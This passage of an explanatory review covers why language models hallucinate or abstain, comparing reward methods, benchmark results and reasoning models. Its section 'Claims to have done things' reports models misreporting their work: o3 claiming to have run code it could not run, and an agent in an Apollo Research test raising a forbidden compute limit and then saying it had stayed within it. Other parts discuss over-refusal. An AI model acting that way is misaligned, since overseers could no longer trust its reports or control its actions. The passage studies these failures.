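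When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, a blind guess among four options scored the same on average as abstaining, and neither model abstained at all. When the reward was 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, while Qwen abstained on 41% and answered 82% of the rest correctly. Before training, Qwen answered every question and got 67.5% right.

Jha and colleagues attribute the difference to better internal calibration in larger models, but the models' different starting accuracies could explain it more simply. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right, so answering everything would earn it an average of −0.06 points. Declining everything earns more than that when the reward for declining is 0 or 0.3, and less when it is −0.25 or −0.5. Granite switched to mostly declining once the reward reached 0, as this comparison predicts. Qwen started at 67.5% accuracy, so answering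 everything would earn it 0.35 points, more than declining everything would earn even at the highest reward of 0.3. Qwen would therefore have lost points by switching to declining everything, even if it was no better than Granite at judging its own knowledge.

Training made Qwen more cautious, which cut its wrong answers by 22.2 per 100 questions but also cut its right answers by 19.5. Its net score therefore rose only from 35 to about 38. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points in the table could be chance, but Granite's collapse is too large to be explained that way.

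When Jha and colleagues trained Granite on difficult mathematics problems, where it had to write its own answer, the trained model instead never abstained. Before training, it had said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of these problems, so there was almost never an abstention to reward during training. They got around this by first fine-tuning the model on examples in which they had changed a random 30% of the answers to "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version declined 39% of the problems. Its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and its right answers from 46% to 35%.

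### Training that avoids the collapse

Gao and colleagues identified how the collapse happens during training. Like Jha and colleagues, they used GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question, scores them, and makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. If a group contains five wrong answers scored −1 and three abstentions scored 0, the abstentions are above average, so training makes the model abstain more.

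Early in training, groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions outnumbered the other groups that affect how often a model abstains. Training therefore pushed the model to abstain before it had learned which questions it could answer. Once it always abstained, all the responses in a group had the same score, so the model had nothing left to learn from. With the smallest batch size, 64, the model quickly reached 100% abstention.

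*KARL* makes the reward depend on whether the model can answer the question at all. If at least one response in the group is correct, right answers earn 1 point, while wrong answers and abstentions lose 1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use binary rewards instead, which encourages the model to try. The second stage uses the new reward for every question.

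The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the Google questions. The last two columns show the result of applying the penalties for thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 to the reported percentages.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Right, % | Wrong, % | Declined, % | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only told to abstain if unsure | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | −16.6 | −127.2 |
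| Binary rewards | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 18.4 | 56.8 | 6.4 | −30.4 |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.0 | −7.4 |

Compared with the untrained model, KARL cut wrong answers by 38.6 percentage points and raised right answers by 4 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as reducing hallucination without sacrificing accuracy, which is true by that comparison. But training the model with binary rewards instead raised the share of right answers to 56.3%. Compared with that version, the model trained with KARL gave 13.6 fewer right answers and 27 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

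KARL is also better only for users who can tolerate some errors. With a penalty of 3, the fixed rewards do better, and they are the only method in the table that beats declining every question, which scores 0. KARL's rewards partly explain this. Suppose training samples eight responses to a question and seven of them attempt an answer. If the eighth abstains, it earns a point only if all seven are wrong, so attempting an answer has the higher expected reward whenever its chance of being right is above about 20%. Under fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the chance has to be above 50%.

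KARL did transfer better to other subjects. On biomedical questions, training with fixed rewards reduced correct answers from 55.8% to 39.0%, while KARL raised them to 57.7%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the model trained with fixed rewards declined 28.1% of the questions, and its correct answers fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. With KARL, they fell only to 62.5%.

Binary rewards removed abstention entirely in these experiments, and they can do the same when developers use them to train reasoning. Gao and colleagues found that when they used only binary rewards in the first stage, the model produced no abstentions for the second stage to reward, and it still never abstained at the end.

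### What released models have done since 2025

OpenAI's comparison of two small reasoning models was an early sign that a commercial developer could greatly reduce guessing. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini got 24% of SimpleQA questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got only 26% wrong, while its share of right answers was just 2 points lower, at 22%. OpenAI defines the hallucination rate as the share of all questions answered wrongly. By the AA-Omniscience definition, which excludes questions answered correctly, the rate fell from 99% to 33%.

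Many of the models that Artificial Analysis has tested since then show similar falls. The following figures come from the accuracy and hallucination rates that Jackson and colleagues listed in March 2026 for the original 6,000 questions. GLM and MiniMax are models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The words in brackets show how much working the model was set to write out before answering.

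| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 55.9 | 40.1 | 4.0 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 50% |
| GLM-4.7 | 29.3 | 63.9 | 6.9 | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 26.9 | 24.9 | 48.3 | 34% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 40.7 | 48.7 | 10.6 | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 37.6 | 32.0 | 30.4 | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 (extra high) | 43.8 | 44.8 | 11.4 | 80% |
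| MiniMax-M2.1 | 20.5 | 53.3 | 26.2 | 67% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26.2 | 65.9 | 7.9 | 89% |

The clearest case is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which improved on Gemini 3 Pro mainly because it was more willing to decline to answer. On the full set of questions, it gave about 1,070 fewer wrong answers and only 39 fewer right ones. Accuracy was almost the same, so greater knowledge can't explain the improvement.

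MiniMax's models went the other way. M2.5 answered more questions correctly than M2.1 but guessed much more often on the rest. OpenAI's rate fell and then rose again, partly because the settings differed. At medium effort, it fell from 80% for GPT-5 to 61% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 reached 80% only at its highest setting. Comparing two releases at different settings can therefore make a change in reasoning effort look like a change in post-training.

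One of OpenAI's later models also guessed often. In April 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, and a net score of 20. These figures imply 37 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of about 86%. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* describes the model as knowing more than its peers but admitting ignorance less often.

A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate in April, at 17%, compared with 64% for Grok 4 in the March results. But it also gave fewer right answers. Its net score was below the top three, and so no higher than about 20, which means its accuracy was at most about 32%, compared with 41% for Grok 4. The two models may differ in size as well as training, so abstention may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

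GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, guessed less than GPT-5.5. Jackson and colleagues gave it a net score of 44, and its accuracy was at most 65%, the figure for the third-placed model. It therefore gave at most about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, and its hallucination rate was at most about 64%.

Artificial Analysis had changed the models that grade answers in the meantime. When it updated its Intelligence Index, which included AA-Omniscience, on 6 August, it reported that more reliable grading had raised scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Differences of a point or two between spring and autumn results may therefore come from the grader, but the change from GPT-5.5 to Astra is much too large for that explanation.

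OpenAI also reports its own hallucination rate, on a different measure, and has revised it. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the first archived copy of the launch post gave rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy from about three hours later gave 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimate of the performance available to users, and Fortune reports that OpenAI kept changing the rate afterwards. Both versions show a large improvement over Sol, but the revision raised the apparent reduction from about 66% to 79%, which is a reason to rely more on outside tests.

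Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% is the lowest that Artificial Analysis reports on the revised test of October 2026. The new questions are unlikely to explain the fall from Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50%. Jackson and colleagues recorded a rate of 14% for Cohere's Command A+ on the old test in August, and the model scored 14% again on the new one. Fable 5.1's rate changed by only a few points. Argon's accuracy is at most about 48%, compared with 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the revised test is harder, so the difference doesn't show how many right answers Google gave up for the lower rate.

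### When a lower rate is not an improvement

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model answers more questions correctly and makes no more errors. In the March 2026 results, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning answered about 22 of every 100 questions correctly and 22 wrongly, and it declined or only partly answered the other 56. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, was 22 out of 78, or about 29%. In August, Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 65% and a net score of 43 for Claude Fable 5, which also implies 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. But there were only 35 questions that Fable 5 did not answer correctly, so its hallucination rate was about 63%.

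Fable 5 and Sonnet 4 gave the same number of wrong answers, and Fable 5 gave almost three times as many right ones. But someone choosing a model by its hallucination rate would prefer Sonnet 4.

A model can also give fewer wrong answers than an earlier one even if their rates are similar. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 61% in March, close to Fable 5's, and gave about 33 wrong answers per 100 questions. Fable 5 gave a third fewer wrong answers because there were fewer questions it couldn't answer.

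At the other extreme, MiniCPM5-1B, with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in August and September, at 1%. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The rate is still useful for someone who expects to ask about things the model doesn't know, but it should appear alongside the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is what most users will experience.

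### Did a change in scoring cause the falls?

Kalai and colleagues predicted that models would keep guessing as long as the main leaderboards rewarded it. In their announcement, they argued that adding a few tests of uncertainty would have little effect against hundreds that measure accuracy alone. Artificial Analysis made a change of the kind they wanted around the turn of 2026, when its widely read ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, began giving some credit for abstaining. Version 4.0 of the index dropped MMLU-Pro and two other tests and added several new ones, including AA-Omniscience, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

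Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 both had much lower rates than their predecessors within about three months. Developers can alter post-training in that time, so the new index, AA-Omniscience, may have influenced them. But some of the largest falls came too early for the index to have caused them. GPT-5-thinking-mini appeared months before the index did. GPT-5.1 came out the week before the index launched, as Artificial Analysis (2025) noted at the time, and its rate was already 31 points below GPT-5's.

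GPT-5.5 came out after the index had begun to credit abstention, but it still guessed on most questions it couldn't answer. A model that guessed often could still rank first on the index if it knew enough. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro took first place in November 2025 with a net score of 13, mainly because of its accuracy.

OpenAI gives a different reason for training models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues cite the company's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, under which expressing uncertainty is better than confidently stating something that may be wrong. This explains why OpenAI would want fewer guesses, but not why its rate fell with GPT-5.1 and then rose again.

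In one respect, the index now rewards abstaining too much. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists the version 5.0 weights as 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. With those weights, the change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro would have added about 2 index points, while the lost accuracy would have subtracted less than a tenth of a point.

The same weights can lower a model's score for answering correctly instead of abstaining. On the revised test, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 of every 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and it declined or only partly answered 10. If it had correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of declining, the gain in accuracy would have added 0.10 index points. But its hallucination rate would have risen from 22 out of 32 to 22 out of 31, which would have subtracted 0.11 points, so its overall score would have fallen slightly. Applying the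 5% weight to the share of all questions answered wrongly would remove this problem, because replacing an abstention with a right answer would leave that share unchanged.

### What abstaining costs

Released models appear to have given up very few right answers for each wrong one they avoided:

| Per 100 questions | Fewer right answers | Fewer wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini to GPT-5-thinking-mini | 2 | 49 |
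| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7 | 17.8 |
| GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 | 2.4 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 3.1 | 16.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B, before and after training with a reward of 0.3 | 19.5 | 22.2 |

The first four comparisons probably understate how many right answers are lost to abstention training. A newer model may know more than the one it replaced, and its additional right answers can offset those it now withholds. This effect was large in the KARL experiment, where the model gained 4 points of accuracy over the untrained version but scored 13.6 points below a version trained to answer everything. To measure the loss in a released model, its developer would have to publish results for two copies that differ only in their abstention training.

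Kalai and colleagues came closer to this by applying the two-answer remedy to four unchanged models. Each model lost some right answers but avoided a larger number of wrong ones. That remedy works outside the model, though, and training could do better or worse.

A model can also decline questions it would have answered correctly, as the R-Tuned Llama did on the science questions. AA-Omniscience is a poor test of this over-refusal because its questions are deliberately difficult. A model could score well on it by declining anything that looks specialised, and the over-refusal would show up only in ordinary use.

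Developers may also worry that users will prefer an assistant that always has an answer. The available evidence doesn't settle this. On the site Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5, which guesses readily, ranked only seventh there for text in April 2026, while Claude Opus models held the top places in most categories. This suggests that frequent guessing isn't enough to make users prefer a model, but people on the site also judge style and helpfulness, and they may not notice when a confident answer is wrong.

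A model often doesn't need to decline completely. If it isn't sure of the heating value of coal coke, it could give a range and recommend checking a table. Kalai and colleagues would give partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty, but the training methods above classify responses only as right, wrong or abstentions. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their reward unsuitable for long answers. A biography may contain thirty claims, of which the model can get twenty-five right. Declining the whole request would withhold those twenty-five, so the model has to leave out or qualify the other five. A developer who wants to reward that needs each claim judged separately.

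## Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

A model that is unsure of an answer can decline to answer or work on the question for longer. Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. Developers train them largely with reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check.

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Their system card (a report on a model's safety tests) showed that they hallucinated more than o1, an earlier reasoning model (OpenAI, 2025), although one might expect the working to catch mistakes. The difference between o1 and o3 was largest on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts.

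| Percentages | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA hallucination rate | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 47 | 44 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 49 | 51 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 20 | 79 |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. It observed that o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more of them right and more of them wrong, and called for more research into the cause. Software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA, and he doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines.

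All three models are reasoning models, so these figures can't show whether reasoning causes hallucination. That would require comparing a reasoning model with an otherwise identical model that doesn't reason.

### How o3 was more often right and more often wrong

OpenAI doesn't specify in the card whether its hallucination rate is a share of all PersonQA questions or only of those attempted. If it is a share of all questions, then out of every 100, o1 got 47 right and 16 wrong and declined 37, while o3 got 59 right and 33 wrong and declined 8. o3 therefore attempted 29 more questions than o1, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If the rate is a share of attempted questions, o3 still attempted far more of them, about 88% compared with about 56% for o1.

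If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions o1 attempted, about 41% of its extra answers were right. Because most of these extra answers were wrong, o3 had a lower net score than o1 (26 versus 31) despite its higher accuracy. On SimpleQA, o3 declined almost no questions, and it gave 2 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones per 100 questions than o1.

Answering more often is one of four mechanisms that could add errors to a reasoning model's output:

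- Answering more often: the model attempts questions that it would otherwise have declined.
- Making more claims per answer: a longer answer has more places to be wrong, even if each claim is as reliable as before.
- Carrying a mistake forward: the model gets something wrong early in its working and builds on it.
- Rewards for the final answer alone: training pays for a correct result whatever the working says, so it discourages neither false steps nor guesses.

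The last of these is a feature of training, and it could produce the first and third.

### Longer answers contain more claims

Fan and colleagues varied how much two models reasoned before answering HalluHard's legal questions. The last column below is each hallucination rate multiplied by the number of claims they extracted.

| Model and reasoning effort | Hallucination rate, % | Claims | Hallucinated claims, approx. |
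|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 46.4 | 1,267 | 588 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 28.8 | 1,449 | 417 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 33.5 | 1,472 | 493 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 25.7 | 1,477 | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 46.2 | 1,184 | 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium | 44.7 | 1,389 | 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 44.8 | 1,454 | 651 |

From low to high effort, Opus's hallucination rate per claim fell slightly, but its longer answers contained about 19% more hallucinated claims. The true increase may be larger, because HalluHard takes at most five claims from each response.

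GPT-5.2 also made more claims when it reasoned, but its hallucination rate fell enough that it made fewer false claims overall. Most of that improvement came from turning reasoning on. The change between low and medium effort is about as large as the differences Fan and colleagues saw when they changed another model's randomness setting, so it may be due to chance.

### Mistakes carried through the working

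The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and, soon afterwards, R1, a reasoning model built on the same base. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) took 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not. They read R1's reasoning and traced most of the errors to incorrect steps. This shows that mistakes in reasoning can lead to wrong answers, but we can't conclude that reasoning does more harm than good, because they left out the questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong.

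Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, looked for two failures in the wrong answers of three reasoning models. In one, which they call flaw repetition, the model keeps returning to the same faulty idea in different words. One model repeated a line of dialogue from a television series until it ran out of space, without ever answering. In the other, the final answer contradicts the reasoning. One model concluded in its reasoning that Freddie Keppard founded a jazz band, but then gave Fred Hager as its answer.

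Flaw repetition occurred in 6% to 18% of the wrong answers, and a mismatch between the reasoning and the final answer in 1% to 5%. Even for the worst model, more than three-quarters of the wrong answers had some other cause. Another language model did the labelling, so these shares are approximate.

Better evidence would come from planting a false premise in a model's reasoning and checking whether the model corrects it. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a review from October 2026, proposes a test of this kind. As direct evidence that models reuse errors, it cites an attack in a single setting, in which researchers stored forged reasoning and fed it back to a model.

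### Rewards that pay only for the final answer

Li and Ng analyse training in which a correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. After each attempt, training adjusts the parameters to make that attempt more likely, in proportion to its reward. Let p be the model's chance of being right and G the size of the adjustment after a success. In a simplified version of their argument, the adjustment has

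- mean = p × G
- standard deviation = √(p(1 − p)) × G

The standard deviation is therefore √((1 − p)/p) times the mean. When p is one half, the two are equal. When p is 1%, the standard deviation is about ten times the mean, so the model learns nothing from most attempts and then takes a large step. Li and Ng describe this variance as extremely high for small p, which is true only relative to the mean, since p(1 − p) shrinks as p does.

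They also conclude that training has to keep the model's output varied to find rare correct answers, so the model keeps making improbable guesses. They add that a model that always gives the same wrong answer always scores 0, so training never moves it away from that answer.

This analysis explains why outcome-only training can be erratic and can leave a confident error in place, but it explains less convincingly why training would add errors. Li and Ng assume that the model must keep exploring, and they don't show that the resulting variety lasts after training. Their simpler point about credit is more persuasive. Most methods give every token in a response the same credit, so when a false statement precedes a correct answer, training makes the false statement more likely too.

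Their remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), checks the model's reasoning sentence by sentence during training. Each factual training question comes with passages from Wikipedia. A separate model scores a sentence 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither, as with a sentence like "Wait". The response's total score is the score for its final answer plus the average of these sentence scores.

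FSPO then adjusts the credit for individual sentences. In a response that scored above its group's average, training makes most sentences more likely but makes those the passages contradict less likely. In a below-average response, it makes most sentences less likely but makes those the passages support more likely, so a true statement can earn credit even when the answer is wrong.

Li and Ng trained three small models on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct answers before and after training.

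| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 to 58.4 | 48.0 to 83.0 | 39.5 to 52.0 | 35.7 to 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 to 54.0 | 38.4 to 64.7 | 32.0 to 50.0 | 51.6 to 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 to 41.1 | 36.7 to 67.1 | 12.2 to 42.0 | 33.1 to 68.3 |

All three models became better at mathematics and more truthful, so reinforcement learning on reasoning problems doesn't have to increase hallucination. However, the table only compares each model with its starting point, and ordinary training on the same questions might have produced some of the gain. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Li and Ng also compared FSPO with this ordinary training, and FSPO did better on both HaluEval-QA and MATH-500. FSPO needs reference passages for its factual questions, which limits the subjects it can cover.

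### How training removes "I don't know"

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether reinforcement finetuning makes models answer unanswerable questions. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

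The researchers then removed or blurred information in other problems. In one, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has more than one solution. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37, which is only one of the possible answers and fits the numbers from 27 to 44.

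Training made the models decline fewer unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP, a set of word problems, before training and 8% after. Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and repeated the training, rewarding the model for declining those. The table compares the two versions after training.

| Percentages, ordinary training and with 10% unanswerable | Declined, UMWP | Declined, factual questions | Average accuracy, five maths tests |
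|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 and 81 | 1 and 94 | 53 and 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 and 85 | 9 and 99 | 53 and 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 and 79 | 1 and 70 | 34 and 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 and 4 | 16 and 35 | 49 and 47 |

Three of the models learned to decline while losing only two or three points of accuracy. The smallest needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems. Declining carried over to factual questions such as where all aliens are located, so Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. But the study tested accuracy only on mathematics, so its results don't rule out over-refusal. A model that declined every factual question would also score close to 99% in the third column.

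*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers many more kinds of question. It combines 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The main score is the share of such questions on which the tested model does not give a definite answer. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

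In one comparison, two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which developers had made them, and they did worse even on mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt in their working but left it out of the final answer. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

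Outcome-only rewards can't fully explain the 24% drop, because both reasoning models were trained on worked examples and had no reinforcement learning of their own. Examples that always end in a definite answer could also teach a model to answer when it should abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found more direct evidence about reinforcement learning in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question as the model learned from examples and human preferences, then declined after reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

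They also cut off one model's reasoning at different lengths, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, its accuracy rose, but it abstained as often as before or less often. Training was the same in every run, so the extra reasoning itself made a difference. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to find something that looks like an answer. The result may not hold for every model, since a similar test on o1 gave mixed results.

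### Rewarding a model for doubting its working

In *REIN* (August 2026), Huang, Yu and colleagues try to correct faulty reasoning and excessive guessing together. They train a model to write out its reasoning, then a short judgement of whether that reasoning is reliable, and then an answer. The model earns a reward when its judgement is right, including when it correctly rejects its own reasoning.

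A second reward covers abstention. During training, the model generates 16 responses to each question. Saying "I don't know" earns a point if none of them is correct and loses a point if at least one is. This resembles the KARL reward, but KARL doesn't require the model to assess its draft.

Huang and colleagues report that REIN cut hallucination by 58% to 72% compared with the base models, which had not been through post-training. They measure hallucination as the share of wrong answers that the model judged reliable, so a model could improve on this measure without giving fewer wrong answers. Their other figures show that Qwen2.5-7B did give fewer wrong answers. Averaged over four tests, the base version got about 35 of every 100 questions wrong, and the version trained with REIN got about 19 wrong, a fall of 46%.

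The ordinary assistant version of the same model is a fairer comparison. It got about 71 questions right and 29 wrong. REIN gave about a third fewer wrong answers and almost the same number of right ones. These tests cover mathematics, science and common sense, so they don't show how the method would handle obscure facts.

### The same two models on different tests

Reasoning training can improve a model's results on one test and worsen them on another. Yao and colleagues tested V3 and R1 on factual recall, while Li and Ng tested common misconceptions and the ability to judge whether an answer is correct.

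| Percentage correct or truthful | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| TriviaQA | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| HaluEval-QA | 70.6 | 51.8 |
| HalluQA | 59.1 | 51.1 |

R1 recalled more facts but did worse on the other three tests. It also did much worse than V3 on Vectara's summarisation test in early 2025. The facts needed for a summary are already in the document, so recalling others helps little and may lead a model to add material that the document doesn't contain.

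Li and Ng conclude that reasoning training dramatically increases hallucination, but in their results OpenAI's o1 scored better than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason step by step, on all three tests. Some of their lowest scores are hard to interpret. HaluEval-QA offers two candidate answers, so random choice should score about 50%, yet one small reasoning model scored 11.6%. That model probably failed to give usable answers to many questions, which is a different problem from choosing false ones.

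Yao and colleagues argue that the result depends on how developers train the reasoning. They compared 12 reasoning models with versions that didn't reason:

- Worked examples followed by reinforcement learning: all four models, including R1, became more accurate on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA.
- Reinforcement learning alone: all three became less accurate on TriviaQA, by 5.6 to 29.9 points, and two of them also did worse on SimpleQA.
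- Worked examples alone: the average over both tests fell for all five, by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

These figures measure accuracy, which is a poor guide to hallucination. On PersonQA, o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 but also hallucinated more. A model that repeats itself until it runs out of space counts as inaccurate, even though it never states an answer.

Yao and colleagues found some further support for their argument in the models' confidence. They asked each question ten times and compared how often a model repeated its most common answer with how often that answer was right. The average gap between the two narrowed from 0.146 to 0.12 in a model that had both stages of training, and widened in the three models they checked that had only one.

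They also trained a small program to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. The program was less accurate on models with only one stage, and they concluded that training had erased some of those models' information about their own uncertainty. But nine of the program's ten accuracy figures are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores. A program that always predicted "right" would produce those same figures, so the result is weak evidence that training erased any of this information.

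Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they trained none of the models themselves. The models differ in training data and other settings as well as in training stages. A January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describes the effect of the full two-stage process as still debated.

### Turning reasoning on and off

Reasoning clearly helps when the question contains everything needed to answer it. For example, spelling out "DEEPSEEK" before counting its Ds turns one hard judgement into several easy ones.

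For questions that depend on facts, HalluHard compares several models with reasoning on and off. The coding column again counts responses instead of claims.

| Hallucination rate, %, reasoning off and on | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8 and 46.9 | 91.1 and 87.3 | 92.8 and 83.8 | 50.3 and 41.2 | 71.8 and 64.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4 and 33.5 | 79.4 and 75.3 | 72.7 and 74.0 | 36.8 and 32.2 | 58.8 and 53.8 |
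| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.4 and 55.7 | 90.1 and 88.6 | 89.0 and 88.1 | 67.8 and 74.6 | 75.8 and 76.8 |

Reasoning lowered GPT-5's hallucination rate in every area, but by less than four points on research questions. Working through a question can't supply details of a paper that the model never learned. With reasoning, DeepSeek's rate was slightly lower in three areas but higher in coding, which raised its average by a point. Fan and colleagues do not consider this a meaningful difference.

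In a separate test with short questions, GPT-5.2 declined to answer significantly more often when it reasoned, especially on obscure subjects, while DeepSeek tended to decline less often. Reasoning therefore doesn't always make models guess more, and the losses that Kirichenko and colleagues measured may not apply to models with different training.

### Claims to have done things

Some of o3's false statements were about its own actions. In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned the claim, the model defended it with invented details. Transluce suggested that rewarding only outcomes during training might contribute, as might the model's inability to see its reasoning from earlier turns. When asked how it had reached an answer, it had to reconstruct the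 method and could give a plausible but false account.

OpenAI's system card describes related behaviour in tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems. Apollo limited an agent to 100 computing credits for a job that needed more and told it not to change the limit. The agent raised the limit to 500. When an administrator asked about the credits, it said it had stayed within the original limit. In another test, o3 promised not to use a certain tool and then used it.

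A gap in knowledge can't explain the agent's answer about the credits, because the agent had itself changed the limit. But Apollo had strongly pushed the models to pursue a goal, so these cases don't show how often such reports occur in normal use. OpenAI reports that o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1 on Apollo's tests for scheming, so this behaviour didn't simply increase with the newer models.

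OpenAI later tested another kind of false report by removing the images from questions about pictures. o3 usually answered as if it had seen them, while GPT-5 seldom did. Both models reason, so reasoning alone can't explain o3's answers. The test covers only claims about images, so GPT-5's improvement doesn't show that its reports on code it has run are true.

### Is reasoning itself to blame?

The experiment by Song and colleagues is the clearest evidence that the rewards cause hallucination. They kept the models and the training method the same, but changed a tenth of the problems to unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining those. Qwen2.5-7B still wrote out its working, but the share of unanswerable problems it declined rose from 1% to 81%. FSPO and REIN also reduced errors in models that reason. All these experiments used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, so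 the size of the effect in a leading model is uncertain.

Reasoning itself can contribute to hallucination. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained less when they reasoned for longer, even when training was the same. GPT-5.2 also guessed more often on AA-Omniscience at its highest effort setting than at medium. Once training has taught a model to always look for an answer, more time to think can make it more likely to settle on one.

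*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* points out that most comparisons between released models can't separate these causes, because data, rewards and training methods change together. It recommends starting from one base model, assigning different rewards at random, and keeping everything else fixed over several runs.

The 2025 rise was not permanent. GPT-5-thinking-mini guessed far less than o4-mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro far less than Gemini 3 Pro. *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models against simulated worlds whose true state the testers know, found that two newer models hallucinated slightly less with reasoning. On its hardest grid-world settings, Claude Opus 4.6's rate was 17.8% with reasoning and 19.5% without, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 17.9% with and 20.0% without. In those settings, o3 had the lowest rate, 15.5%, so its poor result on PersonQA didn't extend to every kind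 of hallucination.

Frequent guessing did return in some 2026 models, such as GPT-5.5, whose hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was higher than GPT-5's.

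## Why do invented citations persist?

When a model guesses at the authors or title of a publication, it can produce a reference to something that doesn't exist. Anyone with a search engine can usually discover this in a minute or two, and some recent models invent fewer references than older ones when researchers give them the same requests. Yet the number of invented references in published papers has grown steeply since 2023.

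### Easy to imitate and hard to get right

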